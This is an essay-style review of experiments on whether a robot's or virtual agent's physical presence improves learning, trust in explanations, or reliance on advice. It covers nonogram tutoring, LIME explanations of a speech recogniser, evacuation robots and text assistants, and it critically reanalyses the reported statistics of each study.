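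## Puzzle advice from a robot tutor, its video and its voice

People in the mock cafeteria could take the food Pepper pointed at without knowing why it was healthy. Advice on how to solve a puzzle is harder to follow blindly, because learners have to work out where it applies. In *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains*, Leyzberg, Spaulding and colleagues (2012) used such advice to test whether people learn more from a robot in the room than from its video or voice. Their 100 participants, mostly Yale students, improved most with the robot in the room. Several other experiments with robot tutors found no such benefit.

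### Ten lessons about nonograms

A nonogram is a grid of empty boxes with numbers beside each row and above each column. The numbers give the lengths of the runs of boxes to shade. A row marked "4 2", for example, needs a run of four shaded boxes, a gap of at least one box, and then a run of two. The solver has to find a pattern that fits every row and column.

The researchers identified ten strategies and recorded a lesson of 21 to 47 seconds on each, with an animated example on the computer screen. One lesson deals with an empty row of ten boxes that needs a single run of n boxes, where n is more than five. If the run starts as far left as possible, it covers boxes 1 to n. If it ends as far right as possible, it covers boxes 11 − n to 10. The boxes that these two positions share must be shaded wherever the run lies, and there are

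n − (11 − n) + 1 = 2n − 10

of them. With a run of eight, the solver can therefore shade the middle six boxes at once.

Participants had up to 15 minutes for each of four puzzles. One group of about 20 people received no lessons. In the other four groups, a tutor interrupted each puzzle three times to give a lesson, either when the person had made no move for 45 seconds or when they had filled a quarter, half or three-quarters of the grid.

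Three of these groups had personalised lessons, one from the robot's voice, one from a video of the robot and one from the robot in the room. The program kept a score for each strategy, which rose when the person used the strategy and fell when they missed a chance to use it. It then chose the lesson on the lowest-scoring strategy that would help with the current grid. The remaining group also had the robot in the room, but the program chose their lessons at random from those that applied to the grid.

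The robot, called Keepon, is small, yellow and shaped like a snowman. It turned to face people when it spoke and looked back at the screen when the lesson mentioned the example. Between lessons, its head often followed the mouse cursor.

### How much faster people became

The fourth puzzle was the first one rotated 90 degrees, so it was equally difficult and needed the same strategies. The researchers saw no sign that anyone noticed this. The table shows the average solving time in minutes, counting 15 minutes for anyone who ran out of time.

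| | Puzzle 1 | Puzzle 2 | Puzzle 3 | Puzzle 4 | Puzzle 1 minus puzzle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 13.6 | 13.0 | 12.3 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
| Robot, random lessons | 13.8 | 12.5 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Voice, personalised lessons | 12.6 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Video, personalised lessons | 12.8 | 11.1 | 9.9 | 8.7 | 4.1 |
| Robot, personalised lessons | 12.7 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 7.6 | 5.1 |

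Leyzberg and colleagues report that people who had personalised lessons from the robot in the room improved by 5.8 minutes on average, compared with 3.9 for the video (p = 0.048) and 3.4 for the voice (p = 0.04). Calculated from the reported standard deviations, the robot's advantage was 0.64 standard deviations over the video and 0.69 over the voice, which is fairly large for a change in how a tutor delivers the same lessons.

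However, the robot group's solving times imply an improvement of 5.1 minutes, not 5.8. The two figures should agree if they cover the same people, so the researchers may have left someone out of one calculation, or one figure may be a misprint. If the improvement was 5.1 minutes, the robot's advantage shrinks to about 0.3 standard deviations over the video and 0.5 over the voice. Neither would be statistically significant with the 19 or so people per group that the statistics imply.

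The results for the fourth puzzle alone have a similar problem. The paper reports p-values of 0.03 for the robot compared with the video and 0.02 for the robot compared with the voice, but recalculating them from the printed averages and standard deviations gives about 0.23 and 0.14. The robot group was the fastest on each of the last three puzzles, but the evidence that the robot's presence caused this is weaker than the paper suggests.

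### Solving a puzzle and rating a lesson

People with personalised lessons rated their understanding about equally, at 6.4 with the robot in the room and 6.6 with the video or the voice. From these ratings alone, the researchers would have had no reason to think that the robot helped. Solving times measure comprehension better because people had to recognise where a strategy applied on a new grid and use it correctly.

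*Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) describes a more recent experiment in which people handled the wires of a lamp while following a robot's spoken repair instructions. They rated their understanding about the same as users of an earlier online version did (4.25 against 4.21), but rated trust and competence lower (4.87 against 5.74). None of these ratings measure whether either group could have repaired another lamp without help.

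Solving time depends on effort and concentration as well as comprehension. The tutor was still giving lessons during the fourth puzzle, so some of the improvement may have come from timely help rather than from learning. A fifth puzzle without a tutor would have shown what people could do alone.

### Why the robot might have helped

Leyzberg and colleagues suggest that people may have paid closer attention to the robot because it was unusual, or taken its advice more seriously because it seemed to have more authority. Attention could improve understanding directly, since people who miss part of a lesson can't apply it. Authority would instead increase compliance, by making people willing to try a strategy when they would rather continue in their own way.

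Compliance alone can't explain faster solutions, because a nonogram lesson teaches a general rule, and people who try to apply it without understanding it will shade the wrong boxes. In the experiment where a robot asked people to throw books away, by contrast, they could obey without understanding the request. Compliance could still have contributed to the faster solutions, because people who try a strategy more often get more practice with it.

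Feeling watched might also have made people work harder, but the group given random lessons provides some evidence against this. The same robot sat beside them, and they were the slowest group on the first puzzle. By the fourth puzzle, they had improved by 3.5 minutes, no more than people who heard personalised lessons from a voice. Choosing the right lessons and having the robot in the room each seem to have made a difference of about 1.6 minutes in solving time.

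People who had the robot in the room also found their tutor less annoying or distracting than people who had other forms of it (4.7 against 6.1). The tutor interrupted everyone twelve times, so some people may have resented the voice and listened less carefully.

The program's records could help separate these explanations, since it tracked when people used each strategy and when they missed a chance to use it. If the robot improved attention or compliance, people should have used a strategy more often after the lesson on it. If it only made them work harder, they should also have become faster at steps that no lesson covered. The researchers do not report this comparison.

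### Lower German scores after meeting a robot

*Linguistic alignment with artificial entities in the context of second language acquisition* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Straßmann and Krämer, 2016) describes an experiment with 130 people learning German. The researchers hoped that learners would copy the tutor's words and grammar, as people often do in conversation, and that this would improve their German. The tutor was a Nao robot in the room, a virtual version of it, or a voice with a plain blue screen.

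Learners spent about 50 minutes describing pictures and playing language games with the tutor. Before and after the session, they took a test in which they restored damaged words in short texts. The average score fell from 55.8 to 51.9 out of 100, probably because people were tired by the second test. Those who had met the robot scored lower than the others (p = 0.003).

The researchers noticed that people were more excited to meet the physical robot, and that some explored or photographed it. They suspect the robot distracted some learners from the tasks. Distraction could also explain why people recalled less after a health interview with a robot.

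But the robot group may have been weaker at German before the session. The researchers report the difference as a main effect of the tutor's form, which in this kind of analysis averages the scores from before and after the session. If the robot had lowered people's scores, the groups should have changed by different amounts between the two tests, but the researchers report no such interaction.

The test also covered general German rather than material the tutor had taught. One session of games is unlikely to improve someone's general language ability, so the second test may have measured concentration more than learning. In the nonogram experiment, by contrast, the final puzzle required the strategies the tutor had just explained.

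### Eight English words and a map of climate change

In *When Even a Robot Tutor Zooms*, Kanero, Tunalı and colleagues (2021) gave 100 Turkish-speaking adults a 15-minute Zoom lesson on eight rare English nouns, such as "dromedary" and "cupola", and then tested them on those words. Half saw a Nao robot as the tutor, and the other half saw a moving sound wave. Both groups heard the same recordings of a human voice, altered to sound robotic.

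After the lesson and again a week later, people had to produce each word from its definition and match each word to a picture. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the four tests. The robot gestured during the lesson but stood still while it pronounced the words and their definitions, so that its motors would not drown out the speech. Its body could therefore do little to help or distract people while they heard the words and definitions.

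Nobody was in the room with the robot, so this experiment tests the effect of a visible body, not of physical presence. Kanero and colleagues also compared the results with those of an earlier lesson that a robot gave in person, and again found no significant difference, but they had not assigned people at random between the two studies.

Ackermann, Henke and colleagues tested 56 students in German secondary schools for *Physical embodiment and anthropomorphism of AI tutors*. The students spent an hour with Betty's Brain, a program in which they learn about a subject by teaching it to a computer character. They read about climate change and drew a map of its causes and effects, and a tutor gave them a hint every ten minutes. A randomly chosen half read the hints beside a still picture of the robot Pepper. The others heard them from Pepper itself, which was in the classroom and also gestured.

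Students with the physical robot completed 54% of the map on average, and those with the picture completed 47%. The difference, 0.37 standard deviations, is not statistically significant. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 0.2 standard deviations in favour of the picture to 0.9 in favour of the robot. That range includes the benefit that Leyzberg and colleagues reported, so this experiment does not contradict theirs.

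It also provides little support for a benefit from the body. The robot spoke its hints, while the on-screen tutor gave them as text, so any advantage might have come from the voice. The robot group also had more male students (81% against 59%), and male students did better on the task. Adjusting for gender would reduce the correlation between the robot's presence and performance from 0.18 to about 0.11.

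The students also rated how sociable the tutor seemed, on qualities such as warmth and friendliness. Those who found it more sociable made less progress, whether or not the robot was in the room. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that a sociable tutor may distract students, but acknowledge that students who were already struggling may have seen it as more sociable.

### Do robots teach better than tablets?

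Social robots are expensive and often misunderstand children's speech, so schools have little reason to buy one if a tablet teaches equally well. *Social robots* (de Winter, Dodou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 146 studies, cites several experiments in which robots taught no better than screens. One compared a robot, a tablet and a human teacher for learning letters and found no significant differences.

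A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Second language tutoring using social robots*, Vogt, van den Berghe and colleagues (2019) gave 194 young children seven English vocabulary lessons. The children learned and retained words about as well from a robot as from a tablet application, and the robot did not teach better when it illustrated the words with gestures. Vogt and colleagues had published their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to select the most favourable analysis afterwards.

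The best reply to this argument is that the benefit may be real but too small for most experiments to detect. When de Winter and colleagues averaged the studies that compared a robot with a tablet, a laptop or a virtual robot, the robot had an advantage of 0.20 standard deviations. Judging from their statistics, the average covers 26 studies and has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.35. An experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. Many experiments that found no significant difference are therefore consistent with a small benefit.

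Other differences between the robots and the screens may explain some of this advantage. In three of the four studies with the largest benefits, the robot offered extra activities or more interactive feedback. Without those three, the average falls to about 0.12, and the interval just includes zero. This test is harsh because it removes only studies that favoured robots. But the average could also be too high because unpublished results are missing from it.

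The same review found that robots assisting a human teacher improved learning by 0.88 standard deviations compared with a teacher alone, while robots replacing the teacher had no benefit (−0.06). The assisting robots provided extra instruction as well as a body, so the 0.88 effect doesn't show that the body helped. A school could test this by giving some classes the robot and others the same exercises on a tablet.

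In *Comparing Robot Embodiments in a Guided Discovery Learning Interaction with Children*, Kennedy, Baxter and Belpaeme varied only whether the robot teaching the lesson was real or virtual. Children of about eight sorted pictures of aliens between two planets, and had to discover that those with yellow legs belonged on the purple planet. The robot gave hints but never stated the rule. The children learned, with no significant difference between the two robots. But the analysis covered only 26 children, so a difference would have had to be about 0.8 standard deviations to be significant.

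### Novelty, session length and the task

Robots are still unfamiliar to most people, so their effects in a first session may not last. To look for this novelty effect, Ackermann and colleagues divided their hour into two halves. In the first half, students with the physical robot reported somewhat more enjoyment than the others (2.06 against 1.76), although the difference was significant in only two of four analyses. In the second half, the difference was smaller (1.72 against 1.59) and not significant.

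Kanero and colleagues found a similar change in first impressions. Before the lesson, people expected to like the robot more than the voice, but after 15 minutes they rated the two tutors about equally.

Most of these experiments lasted a single session, so novelty alone can't explain why some found gains and others found losses. Session length doesn't explain the difference either.

| What people practised | Time with the tutor | Robot compared with | Result for the robot |
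|---|---|---|---|
| Nonogram strategies | About 40 minutes | Its video and its voice | Faster solutions |
| German conversation | About 50 minutes | A virtual robot and a voice | Lower test scores |
| Eight English words | About 15 minutes | A voice (the robot was on video) | No clear difference |
| A map of climate change | 60 minutes | A picture with written hints | No clear difference |
| Sorting aliens | 5–10 minutes | A virtual robot | No clear difference |
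| English vocabulary | Seven lessons | A tablet | No clear difference |

De Winter and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which courses of one to four weeks had larger effects than shorter ones, although longer courses might be expected to favour tablets as the excitement of a robot wears off. That analysis counted some chatbots as robots, so it is only indirect evidence about physical bodies. In de Winter and colleagues' own data, people learned more when training lasted longer, but this is their total learning, not the amount a robot added.

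The way the robot directs attention may matter more. Keepon interrupted the puzzle to give a lesson, and turned towards the screen when people needed to look at the example, so any interest in the robot could lead them back to the material. In the German session, the tutor stayed with people throughout their conversation and games, and those who were curious about the robot had to divide their attention. Researchers could test this by repeating the nonogram experiment with a robot that faces the learner throughout each lesson. If the original robot helped by directing attention, this one should teach no better than the voice.

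## A virtual agent that explains a speech recogniser's decisions

People who depend on an AI system may need to know why it made a decision, such as turning down a loan or mishearing a word, so that they can judge when to trust it. Researchers in explainable AI often use charts or highlighted pictures to show this, but many users find them hard to read. A character that talks users through the picture might help them understand it, or might only make them more comfortable with it.

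Weitz, Schiller and colleagues (2020), in *Let me explain!*, tested a virtual agent that explained a speech recogniser's decisions. The more humanlike the presenter was, the more people trusted the recogniser. However, the experiment can't show how much of this extra trust was due to the agent's body, or whether anyone understood the recogniser better.

### Finding the sounds that led to an answer

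The recogniser was a neural network trained to recognise 35 English words. The researchers displayed each recording as a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. They used a method called LIME to find which parts of the spectrogram had led to the recogniser's answer. LIME works with any classifier because it needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

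LIME divides the spectrogram into patches and greys out a random selection of them. It records how the recogniser's output changes and repeats this with many other selections. It then fits a simple model that predicts the output based on which patches are visible.

Suppose a recording of the word "seven" has three patches, and the fitted model is

score for "seven" = 0.10 + 0.60a + 0.25b − 0.05c,

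where a, b and c are each 1 if that patch is visible and 0 if it is grey. With every patch visible, the score is 0.90. Hiding the first patch lowers it to 0.30, while hiding the third raises it to 0.95. On the participants' screens, patches that supported the answer, like the first two here, appeared in green, and patches that counted against it appeared in red. Labels marked the phonemes, the small units of sound that distinguish one word from another.

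The simple model only approximates the recogniser, and only for one recording. In this example, the formula adds or subtracts a fixed amount for each patch, so even an easy-to-read picture would misrepresent a recogniser that responds only when two sounds occur together.

*Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (2023) describes a test of LIME's accuracy. The researchers adapted LIME to a system that recognises single phonemes, using recordings in which they knew which part contained the right sound. The most reliable version included that part in its top three in 96% of cases. Weitz and colleagues used the original version of LIME for images and reported no such test, although they chose words that had already produced comprehensible pictures.

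### The same comments in three forms

Sixty people, most of them men in their twenties, spoke the same ten words into a microphone. After each word, the screen displayed the recogniser's answer, its confidence, and the highlighted spectrogram. The recogniser was certain to get two of the words, "core" and "eleven", wrong because they were not among the 35 it had been trained on. When it made a mistake, people saw pictures for its three most probable answers.

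The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 15. One group had only the screen. The other three also received comments from an agent called Gloria, either as text in a separate window, as a synthetic voice, or as the same voice with an animated character who moved her lips, gestured and pointed at the spectrogram. Gloria might say that the system was "pretty sure" it had heard "seven", or that the second phoneme had counted strongly in favour of the answer.

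At the end, everyone filled in a questionnaire about their trust in the recogniser.

| | No comments | Text | Voice | Voice and body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 4.48 | 4.89 | 5.12 | 5.42 |
| Standard deviation | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The researchers had predicted this order, and their test for a steady rise in trust across the four groups was significant (p = 0.001). Differences between the groups accounted for 16% of the variation in trust (R² = 0.16). In a smaller 2019 study, the same team had found that people trusted a speech recogniser more when a virtual agent presented the pictures.

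### How much of the rise came from the body

Weitz and colleagues conclude from a significant trend that text increased trust, a voice increased it further, and a body increased it further still. But the trend does not establish that each addition increased trust. None of the three increases is significant on its own when calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Step | Increase in trust | 95% confidence interval | p |
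|---|---|---|---|
| No comments to text | 0.41 | −0.27 to 1.09 | 0.23 |
| Text to voice | 0.23 | −0.42 to 0.88 | 0.48 |
| Voice to voice and body | 0.30 | −0.25 to 0.85 | 0.28 |

The trend test can be significant anyway because it depends mostly on the two end groups. It gives the four averages weights of −3, −1, 1 and 3, which produces

3 × (5.42 − 4.48) + (5.12 − 4.89) = 2.82 + 0.23 = 3.05.

More than 90% of this total comes from the difference between the group with the animated character and the group with no comments. If the text and voice groups had swapped averages, the trend would still have been significant (p ≈ 0.01).

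The results also fit a simpler explanation, that comments raise trust in whatever form people receive them. The three groups with comments averaged 0.66 points higher than the group without (p is about 0.01) and did not differ significantly from one another (p is about 0.22). The body may still have helped, since its estimated effect is 0.4 standard deviations. But an experiment would need about 100 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Weitz and colleagues had planned for 60 people in total because the effect in their 2019 study was large.

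The group with no comments also had less help than the others. Gloria partly repeated what was on the screen, but she put it into words, which matters to someone who has never seen a spectrogram. The difference between that group and the rest may therefore come from the comments themselves rather than their humanlike delivery.

The comparison between text and voice has a different confound. The text was in a separate window, so people had to look away from the picture to read it, while those who heard the comments could keep looking at the picture. The researchers asked the text group how often they had read the comments but did not report the answers.

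Written explanations can raise trust without a virtual agent. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts that explained AI decisions in seven scenarios, such as assessing credit risk or finding a defect on a circuit board. Everyone saw each chart once alone and once with an explanation written by a language model. The text raised average trust from 3.76 to 4.01 on a five-point scale (p < 0.001), and the estimated effect was positive in all seven scenarios.

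Weitz and colleagues contrast their result with an older experiment by van Mulken and colleagues, in which giving an interface a humanlike character did not significantly increase trust. Weitz and colleagues suggest that the characters of that time were not good enough. Better animation may well matter, but the two results hardly disagree, because adding a body to the voice didn't significantly increase trust in the newer experiment either.

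### Trusting an explanation and understanding it

People's ratings of Gloria followed a different pattern from their trust in the recogniser. They found her most comprehensible, trustworthy and likable when they heard only her voice, and most helpful when they could also see her. If seeing Gloria had made people trust the recogniser more by making her seem more trustworthy, they should have rated her most trustworthy when they could see her. The researchers did not report whether these differences were significant, so they could be due to chance.

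People's opinions of the pictures did not clearly improve either. They rated the pictures' sufficiency at around 4 out of 7 on average, with no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.495). The published statistics suggest that this, like the test for trust, was a test for a steady rise. Some participants wanted to ask questions, and others wanted to see how the picture would have looked if the recogniser had chosen the right word. LIME could not have provided that picture for "core" or "eleven", because the recogniser had no score for a word it had never learned.

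The experiment did not test whether people understood the recogniser. Someone who understood it should have trusted it with "seven" but doubted it with a word outside its vocabulary. An overall trust score can't show whether people made this distinction. The recogniser was equally reliable in every group, so the extra trust may have been overtrust. The experiment also did not measure reliance, for example by letting people accept or correct the recogniser's answers.

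In two studies that Weitz and colleagues cite, other researchers tested comprehension of such pictures by showing people highlighted photographs and having them guess which answer an image classifier had given. They guessed correctly about 60% of the time, more often than the comparison groups. Weitz and colleagues could have given their own participants a similar task with new recordings and compared the four groups' scores.

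Truss and colleagues measured understanding only by asking people how much they agreed with the statement "I understand how the model works". The written explanations raised this rating from 3.61 to 3.96. People whose rating rose more also tended to gain more trust, and the rise in rated understanding statistically accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations may have improved people's understanding or may only have made them feel that they understood.

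The time people spent on each page gives some reason for caution. The published example explanation is about 200 words long, yet people spent only about 5% longer on pages with explanations than on pages without them, and the difference was not significant. Some people may have skimmed the text, or read it instead of studying the chart.

### Reasons for a recipe from a tablet or a robot

People's ratings of an explanation can also differ from how they act on it. In the food experiment by Koçyiğit and colleagues, published in 2026, people accepted fewer recipes with a robot and a tablet than with a tablet alone. However, they rated the reasons for the recipes slightly higher with the robot, according to the detailed results in *Scientific paper about model and mechanisms for the conflict detection* (2024), a report from EXPECTATION, the project behind the study.

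| Average rating (1–5) | Tablet | Robot and tablet | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked the explanations | 3.41 | 3.48 | 0.92 |
| Found them convincing | 2.95 | 3.44 | 0.16 |
| Found them intuitive | 3.13 | 3.60 | 0.09 |
| Felt the system met their dietary needs | 3.41 | 4.08 | 0.03 |

The difference in the last row was the only significant one among 16 questions, so it could easily be due to chance. Participants also chose a ready-made profile, such as a vegetarian or a fast-food lover, so they may have been judging how well the recipes suited an imaginary person.

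The robot spoke only the name of the recipe and a short reason, such as its low price, while the tablet displayed the ingredients and nutritional information. The researchers divided the content this way because people in a pilot study struggled to remember the details of a recipe when they heard it. A robot's body doesn't remove this practical limit on spoken explanations.

After the program chose a recipe, it used a separate model to identify features that seemed important and gave these as its reasons. As with LIME, such reasons may not match how the program made its choice. People could find the explanation convincing and still form a wrong idea of what the program would recommend next. The questionnaire could not detect this, but asking people to predict the next recommendation could have.

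### Consent forms for patients

In 2009, Bickmore, Pfeifer and Paasche-Orlow reported a small experiment that did test comprehension, in *Using Computer Agents to Explain Medical Documents to Patients*. They wanted to help people with limited health literacy, who have difficulty reading and using medical information, to understand consent forms for research studies.

The team first studied how human experts explain such documents. The experts made hand gestures with 26% of their 1,994 utterances, and 90% of those gestures involved pointing at the page. They were more likely to point when they first mentioned a part of the document. The researchers then programmed an animated woman to do the same with a document on a touchscreen. People could ask her to repeat anything as often as they liked.

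In the experiment, 29 people with an average age of 60 reviewed a form for a genetic research project. An animated agent explained it to nine of them, a human explained it to another nine, and the other 11 read it alone. Everyone then took a knowledge test with a paper copy of the form in front of them.

| | Agent | Human | Reading alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test answers correct | 42% | 39% | 26% |
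| Satisfaction (1–7) | 6.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Likelihood of signing (1–7) | 6.2 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

Both kinds of explanation improved test scores among the 16 people with adequate health literacy, with no significant difference between the agent and the human. The 13 people with limited health literacy, whom the agent was meant to help most, scored 27% on average and did not do significantly better with either explanation than by reading alone. But each combination of literacy and type of explanation had only four to six people, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit.

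People who met the agent understood the form about as well as those who met a human, but said they were far more likely to sign it. Those with limited health literacy were slightly more willing to sign than the others (4.5 against 4.1), although they answered fewer questions correctly. This combination is worrying because a consent form is explained so that people can make an informed decision, which may be to refuse.

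These people did not report feeling more pressure with the agent. Several liked taking their time, and one said she would not ask a human to repeat something more than once, for fear of seeming stupid. The human explainers may also have lowered the scores for their condition, since there were only two of them and participants were less satisfied with them than with reading alone.

The experiment can't show whether the agent's face or body caused any of this, because no group heard or read the same explanation without them. Seven people said the agent's explanations were clear or easy to understand, and one credited the pointing. In the augmented-reality experiment, an assistant's pointing may also have made the task feel easier, but it did not improve people's rankings.

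Different wording might help people with limited health literacy more than a different presenter would. One of the human experts adjusted explanations for people with limited health literacy, leaving out much of the detail and describing the document's structure more. But when someone asked the agent to repeat a point, it used exactly the same words, which helps a person who missed the sentence but not one who found it too difficult. Bickmore and colleagues suggest having the agent check comprehension during the conversation and give more information to people who are struggling.

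Language models have since made rewording much easier. *Applications, Challenges, and Future Directions of Large Language Models*, a review of their use in health communication, lists 30 studies in which the models rewrote medical texts for patients, including 13 on radiology reports. A hospital could give patients the rewritten texts on paper, and would need an animated presenter only if it improved comprehension further.

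### A robot that people followed without learning more

In *Let people fail!*, Matarese, Rea and colleagues (2024) compared what people learned from explanations given by a talking computer and by a humanoid robot. Participants had half an hour to work out how to run a simulated nuclear power plant. Twenty-two people could ask the computer what it would do next and why, another 22 could ask the robot, called iCub, and 11 worked alone.

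For half of the people with each adviser, the reason was the most important factor in the program's decision, such as a low water level. For the other half, it was a contrast explaining why the recommended action was better than the one the person was about to take. Participants in Weitz and colleagues' study had asked for similar comparisons.

When the advisers gave contrasting reasons, the robot was more persuasive than the computer. On the steps where people asked for a reason, they switched from their own choice to the adviser's 65% of the time with the robot and 47% of the time with the computer (p = 0.038). But the two groups did not differ significantly on a final test of how the plant worked, and contrasting reasons did not improve scores with either adviser.

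The evidence for the robot's extra influence is fairly weak. Each of these groups had only 11 people, and the researchers found no such difference with the other kind of reason. They also ran the computer sessions in Germany and the robot sessions in Italy, so the adviser was not the only difference between the groups.

The people who worked alone did best on the test, significantly outscoring three of the four groups that had an adviser. They had damaged the plant more often while practising. Matarese and colleagues suggest that these people learned more because they explored freely, while the others followed recommendations without thinking them through. Those with an adviser also lost practice time waiting for spoken answers, so they took fewer actions. The gap in scores was largest on questions that described the state of the plant and asked what a particular action would do. People could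 not answer these just by remembering the adviser's recommendations.

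## Following a robot or virtual adviser that is wrong

Wrong advice may do the most harm when people have no time to check it. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) staged a fire alarm to test whether people would follow a guide robot. All 26 people in the main experiment followed it, including the half who had just seen it make mistakes.

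### A guide robot in a smoke-filled hallway

In the study described in Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the volunteers, mostly college students, expected to follow a robot to a conference room and read an article there. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. The robot sometimes led people into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice before reaching the right one.

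While people were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When they came out, the robot was lit up and pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked the doorway they had entered through, but everyone went where the robot pointed.

The researchers had expected people to ignore a robot that had already failed. Its mistakes may still have made people somewhat more reluctant, but the experiment couldn't detect this because everyone followed the robot. Only 13 people in the main experiment had seen the mistakes, so the true share who would follow such a robot could be as low as 75%.

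The robot also pointed to a real exit. As Gizmodo noted in its report on the study, people may reasonably have thought it knew where the fire was. Following it therefore showed trust in an adviser with a poor record, but not overreliance in the strict sense of accepting wrong advice.

An additional test came closer to measuring overreliance. The robot pointed six people to a dark room partly blocked by furniture. Gizmodo reported that two squeezed past a couch and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left through the emergency exit. With so few people, the true share who would enter the room could be anywhere from 4% to 78%. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again.

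Georgia Tech Research Institute reports that the researchers thought the robot might have become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists other explanations from their paper. Participants may have realised they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. The last explanation is hard to dismiss because the researchers had asked participants to follow the same robot a few minutes earlier.

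*Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) also found that most people follow a robot when an alarm goes off. Researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% of the 112 participants, some alone and some in groups, followed it.

People don't always follow an evacuation robot. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner mentions another team's simulated evacuation in which the robot got only about 12% of evacuees to follow it.

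### Would a sign have worked as well?

These experiments don't show that people followed the robot because it had a body. To test that, some participants would have needed to get the same directions from something other than a robot. Wagner lists exit signs, floor lighting and broadcast announcements as the usual alternatives.

The building's exit signs marked a different way out from the robot's, but nobody in the main experiment followed them. The signs were already there before the alarm, while the robot lit up after it and seemed to offer new information. An arrow that lit up in the same place might have been just as persuasive. People can also receive bad directions from a voice alone. Wagner notes that during the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, public announcements told people to return to their desks.

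In earlier computer simulations, people had not followed a robot that made mistakes. The real building had smoke and an alarm as well as a physical robot, so any of these could have made the difference. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that feeling in danger may increase reliance, and that people may hand over responsibility for a risky decision. This is the opposite of the suggestion that participants followed the robot because they knew they were safe. Measuring participants' heart rates, or asking how frightened they had been, would have helped to decide between these explanations.

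### A robot that contradicts someone's memory

People have more time to think about a medication reminder than about a fire alarm. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a Furhat, a robot head with an animated face, acting as a family's health assistant. The robot said it was 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembered it being due at 5 p.m. Participants imagined being the user and chose what to do.

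Of the 176, 113 (64%) chose the robot's time and 53 (30%) chose the remembered time. The other 10 gave different answers, and if they are excluded, 68% sided with the robot.

The researchers made four versions of the video. The robot either was sociable, with greetings, empathy and gestures, or gave only the necessary information. When the user questioned the time, the robot either repeated its claim or explained it using its records, which mentioned an iPad and a shared family account.

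The explanation changed what people thought had gone wrong. Without it, 50% blamed the user, most often for misremembering, and 5% suspected that someone else had changed the robot's information. With it, 22% blamed the user and 35% suspected someone else. Decisions varied with these beliefs, as the table shows for the four most common beliefs.

| Most likely reason for the disagreement | People who gave it | Followed the robot |
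|---|---|---|
| The user's mistake | 63 | 87% |
| A fault in the robot | 35 | 46% |
| Someone else changed the information | 35 | 34% |
| A clock change | 16 | 63% |

Among those who chose one of the two times, 63% followed the robot when it explained itself and 73% when it didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, but an experiment would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The robot's transparency may therefore have made people less likely to follow it, by making them suspect an error that they would otherwise have blamed on the user.

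Slightly more people followed the sociable robot than the plain one (74% against 62%), but again the difference was not significant. Gestures were only one of several differences between the two robots, so even a clear result would not have shown the effect of the body alone. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the four versions.

Wang and colleagues describe the results as a tendency towards overtrust. The strongest evidence is that nearly half of those who suspected a fault in the robot still followed it. But the researchers never told participants which time was right, and a stored schedule is often more accurate than someone's memory. The memory in question also belonged to a stranger whom the participants had only watched, so they weren't defending their own. A phone reminder might have persuaded just as many of them.

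### Wrong answers from a text assistant

Knowing how often people accept wrong advice from plain text helps us judge how much a body adds to overreliance. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline. In its first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions in a text chat with GPT-4.5, a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer.

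For the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. Students found out the correct answer after each conversation. The fifth question was one they felt unsure about. The assistant always disagreed with them on that question, so its advice was right for some students and wrong for others.

| | Always right so far | Half right so far | Always wrong so far |
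|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the assistant's fifth answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Switched when that answer was wrong | 96% | 71% | – |
| How often it seemed wrong (1–7) | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| Likelihood of following it in real life (1–7) | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

About 40% would have switched by chance, judging from how unsure they were. Students noticed the assistant's poor record, but most still gave in to the assistant after seeing it make four mistakes in a row. When an assistant with a perfect record argued for a wrong answer, 23 of 24 students accepted that answer.

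A bad record did not reduce reliance when students did not learn the correct answers. Without this feedback, an assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, and one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time. With feedback, the figures were 21% and 67%. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because some of the later experiments ended on questions that people felt sure about.

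People followed the assistant's advice more often when it argued for its answer in conversation than when they saw only a line stating the answer. The assistant was also more persuasive than human advisers who chatted with people about the same kind of question (83% versus 65%).

Wrong advice can therefore be highly persuasive without a face, a voice or a body. The tasks were too different to compare these figures directly with the 68% who sided with the healthcare robot. But these figures show that a high rate of following a robot is not, on its own, evidence that its body persuaded people.

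### Attractive agents with poor answers

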